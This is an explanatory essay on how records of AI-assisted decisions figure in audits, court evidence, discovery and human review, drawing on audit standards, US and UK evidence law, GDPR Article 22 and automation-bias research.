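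To perform the review again, the auditor checks the same invoices for any that the manager should have stopped. This is a good test only if some of them were wrong, and a reliable agent may leave very few errors. The bank could solve this by planting false invoices, with a safeguard to prevent payment. If the manager caught all of 20 typical ones without knowing which they were, the bank could be 95% confident that she misses fewer than about 14% of such mistakes. That would be much better evidence than 12,000 approvals, though she might be more careful if she knew the bank was running tests.

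### When the auditor uses AI

Audit firms must also keep evidence of their own work. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires working papers that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 keeps the experienced-auditor test, and the international standard, ISA 230, has a similar one.

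The firm must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing its report and generally keep it for seven years. After the 14 days, it can add to the file if it records the date, a name and the reason, but it can't remove anything. If the papers are inadequate, a spoken explanation can clarify other written evidence but can't replace it.

The tool's model may well be retired within those seven years, so the firm should save the tool's inputs as well as its outputs.

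AS 1215 also requires the file to include any information the auditor has identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant matter. Suppose an auditor asks an AI tool twice whether a large contract contains a lease. The tool answers yes, then no, and the auditor accepts the second answer. The first answer probably belongs in the file, with an explanation of why it was wrong. Otherwise, an auditor could keep asking until the tool gave an answer that suited the client.

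#### Two examples from the UK

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, has published more detailed advice. Its *AI in audit* (2025) explains which information about an AI tool belongs on the file for each audit and which the firm can keep centrally. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) applies this to two hypothetical tools.

One tool summarises a company's board minutes and cites the passages it used. The firm can tolerate more mistakes in the summaries because the auditor still has to read the minutes. The audit file records that the auditor used the tool and how its output affected later work.

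The other tool reads sales contracts and scores each one for the risk that the company recorded the revenue wrongly. The auditor then tests the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody routinely checks each score. However, the tool can refer difficult questions to a person, and the auditor considers whether the overall results fit what the team knows about the company. The firm trusts the scores largely because of tests it ran before releasing the tool. The file lists the selected contracts, their risk indicators, the auditor's tests and the reasons for thinking the tool was suitable.

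The contract tool is the riskier use of AI, because a person may never look at a contract that it wrongly scores as safe. An inspector could see from the file why the tool selected 60 contracts, but not whether it was right to pass over the others. The arithmetic behind the 59 payments doesn't help, because it applies to random samples, and AS 1105 doesn't allow auditors to project results from deliberately chosen items to the whole population.

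The FRC accepts that a tool's mistakes may be tolerable if using it still makes the whole audit less likely to miss a material error. This seems right in principle, since weak evidence about every contract could be worth more than strong evidence about 30. The FRC adds that it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically, so firms have to use professional judgement. It will therefore be hard for an inspector to show that a firm judged wrongly.

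The FRC has a less convincing suggestion for stopping auditors from misinterpreting a tool's output, which is that the output could include the chain of thought behind it and references to the information the tool considered. The references are useful because the auditor can look them up. But the chain of thought may not reflect how the tool actually produced its output, so an auditor who found it persuasive could trust the tool too much.

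### What audit regulators have found so far

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve and monitor automated tools. It found that none of them formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. When they did monitor tools, they mainly counted the teams using them, typically for licensing.

The firms also acknowledged that their approval processes might not address the added risks of AI, and planned to change those processes. The FRC collected most of its information in 2024, when the firms used generative AI for chatbots and similar assistants but not yet in the audit tools it was reviewing. The review is therefore a poor guide to what firms do now. It also examined the firms' processes without assessing whether AI had caused faults in particular audits.

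The 2026 guidance was the first on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). Barbour notes that the FRC was not responding to deficiencies it had found in audits (*FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, 2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because the largest firms had not been measuring the effect of their tools when the FRC reviewed them.

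COSO gives an example of a company's own controls failing, although it doesn't name the company and may have simplified or invented the details. An accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses each month, based on past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system didn't detect the change and failed to record the monthly expense. The team found the gap when it compared the month's figures with what it expected, but the omission still contributed to a correction the following month. An auditor who sampled only the entries the system had made could have found them all correct and missed the omission.

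In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the US audit regulator had fallen behind on technology. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that she wanted clear principles for how firms should validate and document AI. The PCAOB had amended its standards in 2024 to cover "technology-assisted analysis", though the amendments weren't specifically about generative AI. The PCAOB says they should make auditors who use such analysis less likely to issue a report without enough evidence.

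In 2026 the PCAOB asked for comments on its priorities, including how it could use AI in its own work. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) agreed in its response that AI will change how auditors work and that the PCAOB needs to consider what to do differently.

AS 1215 requires working papers to show who performed the work, but doesn't specify whose name to record when an AI agent tested 10,000 invoices. The natural answer is the auditor who gave the agent the task and checked its results, even if that auditor looked at only 59 of the results.

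## How do courts treat AI records?

If a loan applicant sues a bank for turning her down, the court has to consider that decision, even though an auditor can ignore a loan that was never made. Her lawyers will ask for the bank's file, the bank will want to use parts of it in its defence, and the judge will have to apply rules written mostly with human witnesses in mind. There are three separate questions about any record: whether the other side can get a copy, whether the judge admits it as evidence, and whether it helps win the case. For example, a firm could have an excellent log admitted without difficulty and still lose because of what the log shows.

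### Getting a record admitted in a US court

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. US courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made the statement. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for business records. A record qualifies if someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event it describes. The business must also have kept it in the ordinary course of its work and made such records regularly. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

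In the invented identity check, J. Marsh's note that she had accepted a utility bill would easily fit this exception. A log entry showing that the scoring model returned 0.41 may not need an exception, because the rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts. A federal appeals court held for this reason in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map wasn't hearsay. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

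Text written by an AI agent can be harder to classify. The agent might summarise a phone call in which the woman's employer said she was on probation. Software wrote the summary, but it repeats a statement by the employer, who doesn't work for the bank. The bank could probably use the summary to show what information it had when it refused her, but would need another hearsay exception to use it as proof that she was on probation.

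When an explanation was written also affects whether a court will admit it. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record, because its main use was in lawsuits rather than in running trains. If the bank has a model write an explanation after the woman sues, the bank will face the same objection. An explanation that the bank files with every decision is more likely to be admitted, although it may be no more accurate.

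A company's own statements aren't hearsay when its opponent uses them against it, so the woman can generally put the refusal letter and the staff's notes in evidence without relying on Rule 803(6).

#### Proving that a record is genuine

A party must also *authenticate* a record, which means showing that it is what the party claims. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the record genuine. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result.

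Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying. The bank's systems engineer could sign a certificate for the log of the loan refusal, provided the bank gave the woman's lawyers notice and a chance to object. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of electronic data, which people usually verify by comparing hashes. A hash chain would help the bank if the woman's lawyers alleged that somebody had edited the log. Even with a certificate, they could still argue that the information in the log is wrong.

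Rule 901(b)(9) is a little confusing because it mentions accuracy but sets only the low threshold for authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* uses federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 to examine a suggestion to abolish the rule. The advisory committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, had warned that abolishing it could have unintended consequences for simple machine output.

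### The proposed rule on AI evidence

The bigger gap is in the rules on opinion evidence. Rule 702 requires the bank to show that an expert who testifies that the woman was likely to default used sufficient data and applied reliable methods properly, but the rule doesn't clearly apply if an ordinary employee submits a printout of a model's prediction. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of facial recognition results presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

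Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. Under the version published in August 2025, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if a witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them (*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). The committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice (DOJ) dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

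#### Arguments over the rule

Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the DOJ thought the existing rules were good enough. A witness at a January hearing testified that they had found no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

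Both accounts could be true. Facial recognition isn't generative AI, and a judge who admits a printout without objection may never write an opinion about it. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare.

Some critics also feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to use AI in place of experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". She seems to be right, since the rule would add a test where there may currently be none.

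The objections to the wording were stronger. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* also objects that judges would have to become experts on the reliability of training data. That would be a real burden, but judges already face it when a human expert relies on AI.

In May 2026 the committee revised its draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything generated by a machine. The new version would also require notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

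According to the committee's note on the draft, judges would usually consider whether the training data represents the people involved in the case and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. They would also look at which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. That would give firms a reason to preserve their models as well as their logs.

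If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the committee thinks a court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and showing that its error rate is low. Good results could therefore make up for a missing explanation in court, though not in a refusal letter under Regulation B.

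Rule 707 would probably affect decision records less than its subject suggests. A bank would need to satisfy the rule only if it offered its model's score of 0.41 as evidence that the woman was a bad risk, not if it offered a log to prove that the model returned that score at 14:02:09.

#### Where the rule stands

The committee decided in May not to publish the revised draft for comment and to consult technology experts first. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

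Rule 707 remains a draft as of December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Until then, judges have to rely on the existing rules.

The committee is also holding back a draft rule on deepfakes. A party claiming that an item was fabricated with generative AI would first have to produce some evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. Only fifteen federal judges in a survey reported dealing with the issue, so the committee doesn't think the rule is necessary yet. If the committee adopts it, a firm with tamper-evident records will find the higher standard much easier to meet.

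### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice describes this common-law presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to prove that a computer had been working properly before they could use its output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement, partly because it thought that most computer errors were either obvious or the result of bad data entry. The Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the commission's consultation, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

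At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. That is six or seven times the earlier annual rate. Solicitors Journal puts the figure at over 700, which is roughly the number that the Post Office itself prosecuted.

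A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption with evidence that Horizon was faulty, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, while a subpostmaster could see only what the branch terminal displayed. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

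The High Court finally examined the error log properly in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by more than 500 claimants. In December 2019 it found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

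The records that could have cleared many of these people existed throughout, but disclosure failed. That failure was the main reason the rule on admitting computer evidence was dangerous, because presuming that computers work does much less harm when defendants can see the list of known faults. The branch accounts also looked like a complete record, even though someone outside the branch could have altered them.

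AI makes it harder to apply the presumption that a computer was operating correctly. Horizon produced false shortfalls when it malfunctioned, but an AI agent that misreads 3% of invoices may be operating exactly as its developers expected. Presuming that the agent was operating correctly therefore tells a court little about whether it read a particular invoice correctly.

#### Where reform stands

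In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. The proposals would keep it in some form, according to Mayer Brown. Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in policing, argued in its response that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. The project also wants prosecutors to acknowledge that the errors of probabilistic software can be important evidence for the defence.

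Requiring full proof of a computer's reliability in every case would be expensive, since courts handle large numbers of routine phone records and breath tests, most of which are accurate. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed a cheaper approach, in which the party relying on a computer would first disclose its known bugs, error logs and security standards. That party would have to prove the computer was reliable only if this material raised doubts or didn't exist. This approach would have helped the subpostmasters, and it would suit AI systems if the disclosure also covered their measured error rates.

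In September 2026 the government's website still listed the call for evidence as closed, apparently without a decision. The presumption remains in force.

### What the other side can obtain

In US civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. The documents must be relevant, and the burden of producing them must be proportionate to the needs of the case. A log the bank kept for debugging can be open to discovery even if no regulator required it.

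#### Mobley and UnitedHealth

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's hiring software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed him to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

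In July 2025, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the group also included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday bought after the lawsuit began. She ordered Workday to supply a list of the customers that had switched on HiredScore's AI features. Such a list discloses less than a model's code or scores would, but the case could hardly proceed without it because rejected applicants generally don't know which software an employer used. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

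The litigation over UnitedHealth's coverage decisions has extended to more of a company's files. The families of elderly patients allege that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care, and that staff had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's predictions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. The contracts described decisions by clinical staff and doctors, so the case depends heavily on who or what made the decisions. The court later refused to let UnitedHealth limit the issues in the first stage of discovery. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a broad range of internal documents about nH Predict.

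These documents will support UnitedHealth's account if they show that doctors regularly departed from the algorithm's predictions, and the families' account if they show that doctors approved almost every prediction within seconds.

#### Prompts and chat logs

The largest order for AI logs so far comes from the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. News publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered to search a sample of conversations and hand over only the relevant ones. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million conversations in the sample, with identifying details removed. A firm that receives a similar demand for its agents' logs may therefore not get to choose which entries are relevant.

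In February 2026, two courts ruled on whether prompts can be confidential. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare material about his defence, which he later gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither lawyer–client privilege nor the protection for work prepared for litigation applied, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a woman's ChatGPT conversations because she was representing herself and preparing her own case.

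Both rulings concern people preparing for litigation. The prompts a bank's agent processes to decide on a loan are ordinary business material, so the bank would have a much weaker claim to keep them secret.

#### Trade secrets

Firms often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. US courts usually deal with this through a *protective order*, which lets the opponent's lawyers and experts see the material but forbids them to pass it on or use it for anything other than the case. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a murder defendant's experts be given access to the source code of a DNA analysis program on these terms. In the EU, a court or authority sees the material first, as the Court of Justice held in CK's case.

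An expert who receives a model's code under a protective order may still be unable to check a decision without the data, the settings and enough computing power to run the model. For an AI agent, the saved prompts and tool results would often be more informative than the model's code, and they may contain fewer trade secrets.

### The duty to keep records

A firm must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if its normal schedule would delete them. When the woman's lawyer writes to complain about discrimination, the bank has to stop deleting records related to her case. If she alleges a pattern of discrimination, it may also have to keep the records of thousands of other cases.

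Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when electronic information is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. If the information cannot be replaced, the court can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. It can tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it, so a bank that lost a log of AI decisions through carelessness would not face that presumption.

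Automatic deletion does not excuse a company from its duty to preserve evidence. While facing antitrust claims, Google let employees use internal chats that were automatically deleted after 24 hours. In *Epic v. Google* in 2023, the judge told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found against the company.

Preservation orders can also go too far. In May 2025, the court in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The obligation ended that September, but for several months the order overrode the privacy choices of people who had no part in the dispute over news articles.

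#### What prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice issued guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. The department says the guidance is partly meant to make its assessments predictable (Department of Justice, 2026). Prosecutors consider these programmes when deciding whether to charge a company, so the guidance gives firms a strong reason to keep records.

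The DOJ tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed and decided, what warnings they received, and what the AI system did. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the suggested questions include whether independent staff can rebuild an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

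The guidance also covers *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which an AI provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs. Prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A bank would have a good answer if it saved its own copy of every exchange, but not if it chose the arrangement so that no copy would exist.

The department stresses that the guidance creates no legal obligations and prescribes no method of keeping records. Smalley (2026) notes in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Still, a company facing criminal charges is unlikely to treat the guidance's questions as optional.

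Public bodies have their own rules on records. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that US agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they fail to record their AI interactions.

### Who wins

#### Houston's teachers

A missing or secret record can count against the party that relied on the system. The Houston school district decided which teachers to dismiss using scores from EVAAS, a statistical program that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS, the software company that owned the program, treated its code as a trade secret, and the district could not check the scores itself.

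In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert got limited access to the program under a protective order but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district acknowledged that it couldn't promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that would require rerunning the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores. The federal court ruled that the teachers could take to trial their claim that this violated their constitutional right to due process. It didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets. The court reasoned that if the district couldn't use secret scores fairly, the remedy could be to stop using them.

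The case never reached trial. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

The woman couldn't use the ruling against her lender, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process binds public bodies, not private employers or banks. But at that stage, it was enough for the teachers to show that nobody outside SAS could check the scores. They didn't have to prove that any score was wrong, which would have been impossible for them.

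#### Chatbots and their transcripts

A full transcript settled the facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. He kept a screenshot of its answer, which said he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website with the actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

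The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had supplied no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

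More records wouldn't have helped Air Canada much. A perfect log would have contained the same false answer as the screenshot, and a faithful explanation of why the chatbot gave that answer wouldn't have made it true. Evidence of careful testing might have helped more, since the tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

A chat transcript helped OpenAI defeat a defamation suit in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The transcript showed that ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it couldn't open the document he was asking about. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of such warnings and partly because Walters hadn't shown that the company was negligent or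 that he had suffered any damage.

Both companies' systems gave false answers, and both cases had a clear record of them. The airline had invited a customer to rely on the answer, and he lost money when he did, whereas OpenAI had warned a user who wasn't misled. The transcripts were valuable because they let a court see that difference.

#### A log that proved fault

In 2019 a Tesla running on the company's Autopilot software drove through a T-junction in Florida and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla said it couldn't find important crash data the car had recorded. A specialist working for the victims recovered information from the car's computer showing that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything.

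The evidence counted against both the driver and Tesla. The driver had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, and in August 2025 a jury put two-thirds of the blame on him. It put the rest on Tesla and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Good records can therefore keep a firm from taking all the blame, but they can also prove that it deserves some. A firm that can't produce them may appear to be hiding something.

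#### Blaming the software

Firms have had little success avoiding liability by arguing that their software was responsible for a decision. In 2024 the court in *Mobley* rejected Workday's argument that only employers could be liable for screening applicants. It reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. A vendor may therefore be liable for a decision alongside the firm that used its software.

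The DOJ's guidance takes a similar approach to criminal liability. Robinson reports that handing a task to AI doesn't shield a company or its staff, but a system's unexpected behaviour doesn't by itself make them criminally liable. Prosecutors still have to prove whatever state of mind the offence requires. So for many offences, a log showing that managers saw warnings and carried on would be far more damaging than one showing that the agent misbehaved.

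A firm remains legally responsible when its records are incomplete, but that responsibility can be harder to enforce because the person suing usually has to prove the case. Moffatt could do so because the chatbot had answered him directly. A borrower who is refused a loan has no screenshot of the scoring model, so if the bank lawfully deletes its log before she complains, she may be unable to prove a claim that the log would have supported.

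Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not the refusal of a loan.

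## Does a human reviewer make the decision accountable?

Courts have mostly refused to let firms blame their software, so a firm that uses AI has good reason to want a person's name on each decision. The bank could ask a loan officer to read the agent's recommendation to refuse the woman and press "confirm". A court could then question the officer under oath, and in the EU the bank might escape a restriction on fully automated decisions. But if the officer pressed the button after four seconds, the officer can't tell the court anything that isn't already in the log. In Bovens's terms, the officer can face consequences for the decision but can't give an account of it.

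### When does the law count a person as involved?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the GDPR's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

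A bank can therefore use reviewers at two points. If an officer really decides every case, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the bank relies on an exception instead, the agent can decide, and an officer needs to review only the cases where the applicant objects. That takes far fewer officers, and they have the advantage of hearing what the applicant thinks went wrong.

The wording of Article 22 hasn't changed since 2016, but it may soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which full automation is allowed. Under the proposal, a firm could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the change moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital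 rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

#### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

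The court worried that people would lose protection if the law treated the score as mere preparation and looked only at what the bank did afterwards, according to reasoning quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court relied on the German judges' finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", a phrase that Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* traces to paragraph 48. The court didn't say how often a bank must depart from the scores before it stops drawing strongly on them.

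Suppose an outside company scores a bank's car-loan applicants, and the bank's officers confirm 998 of every 1,000 refusals that the scores suggest. The scoring company would probably be making the decisions. If the bank runs the scoring software itself, the ruling applies less directly, but a regulator could use the same figures to argue that the officers had no real part in the decisions. A bank that wants to rely on its officers' review therefore needs to know how often they disagree with the system, and why.

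#### What regulators look for

European data-protection authorities have long warned that a firm can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch authority quotes that warning in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that describes in unusual detail what real involvement requires. Most of its advice comes under four headings:

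- *Authority.* Reviewers must be able to reject the system's output in practice as well as on paper. In one example, a manager sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has ever told him how to correct it.
- *Competence.* Reviewers need to know enough to make the decision themselves, and to understand roughly how the system reaches its results. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, a team can do the review.
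- *Time.* The authority sets no minimum, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it is wary of daily targets.
- *Information.* Reviewers should be able to consider facts the system lacks. If software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, a reviewer may know that he was at the dentist.

The authority says the document it finished in July 2025 isn't a checklist, so a firm can't prove compliance by ticking boxes. The Dutch government's announcement, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), repeats that human intervention must be more than symbolic.

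British law now contains a similar test. Since February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Most such decisions are lawful in the UK as long as the firm informs people and lets them contest the result. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful. The test is much looser for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently fall outside that definition even if an officer had the opportunity and never used it.

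The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is still working on its advice. In March it published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and the results of talks with more than 30 employers about recruitment software. The regulator found that employers often relied on the software alone, without effective oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. California's rules are more precise. From January 2027, a reviewer there must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

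In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from more than 170 French drivers. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, reports a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). According to a report on Euronext, Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations.

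Good records of who reviewed each account would do much to settle that dispute. Uber has already lost one case because it lacked them. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in some earlier deactivations, partly because the company hadn't shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge.

### What do reviewers catch?

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the largest experiment on the car lender's situation. In it, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic one that discriminated.

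The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but didn't eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

An earlier account of the experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that participants largely ignored the advice. This is consistent with their following both systems equally often, since someone who mostly ignores both would do the same. Reviewers in this experiment seem to have brought their own preferences and been unable to tell good advice from bad, so telling bank staff to trust AI less would not have helped much. These were also experimental decisions, and staff might take more care with a real applicant,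 or less after reviewing hundreds of them.

#### Automation bias

Other experiments did find too much trust in automation. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid missed a problem, students using it caught the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had just the gauges.

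Expertise reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A bank should expect veteran loan officers to catch more of its agent's mistakes than trainees would, but still miss many.

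Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight because firms mostly hand over decisions that the AI already makes well.

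Human review can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose an agent gets 300 of 10,000 loan decisions wrong. The officers reviewing them catch half of those mistakes but also overturn 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions. They fix 150 errors and introduce 194, so the bank ends up with 344 wrong decisions instead of 300.

#### Reviewing language models and agents

Language models give reviewers fluent arguments as well as a recommendation. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, six cases to diagnose with a language model's advice. The researchers planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice given to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others. They presumably resisted some of the bad advice, since copying all of it would have lowered their scores by far more than 12 points, but knowing what AI could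 get wrong did not fully protect them.

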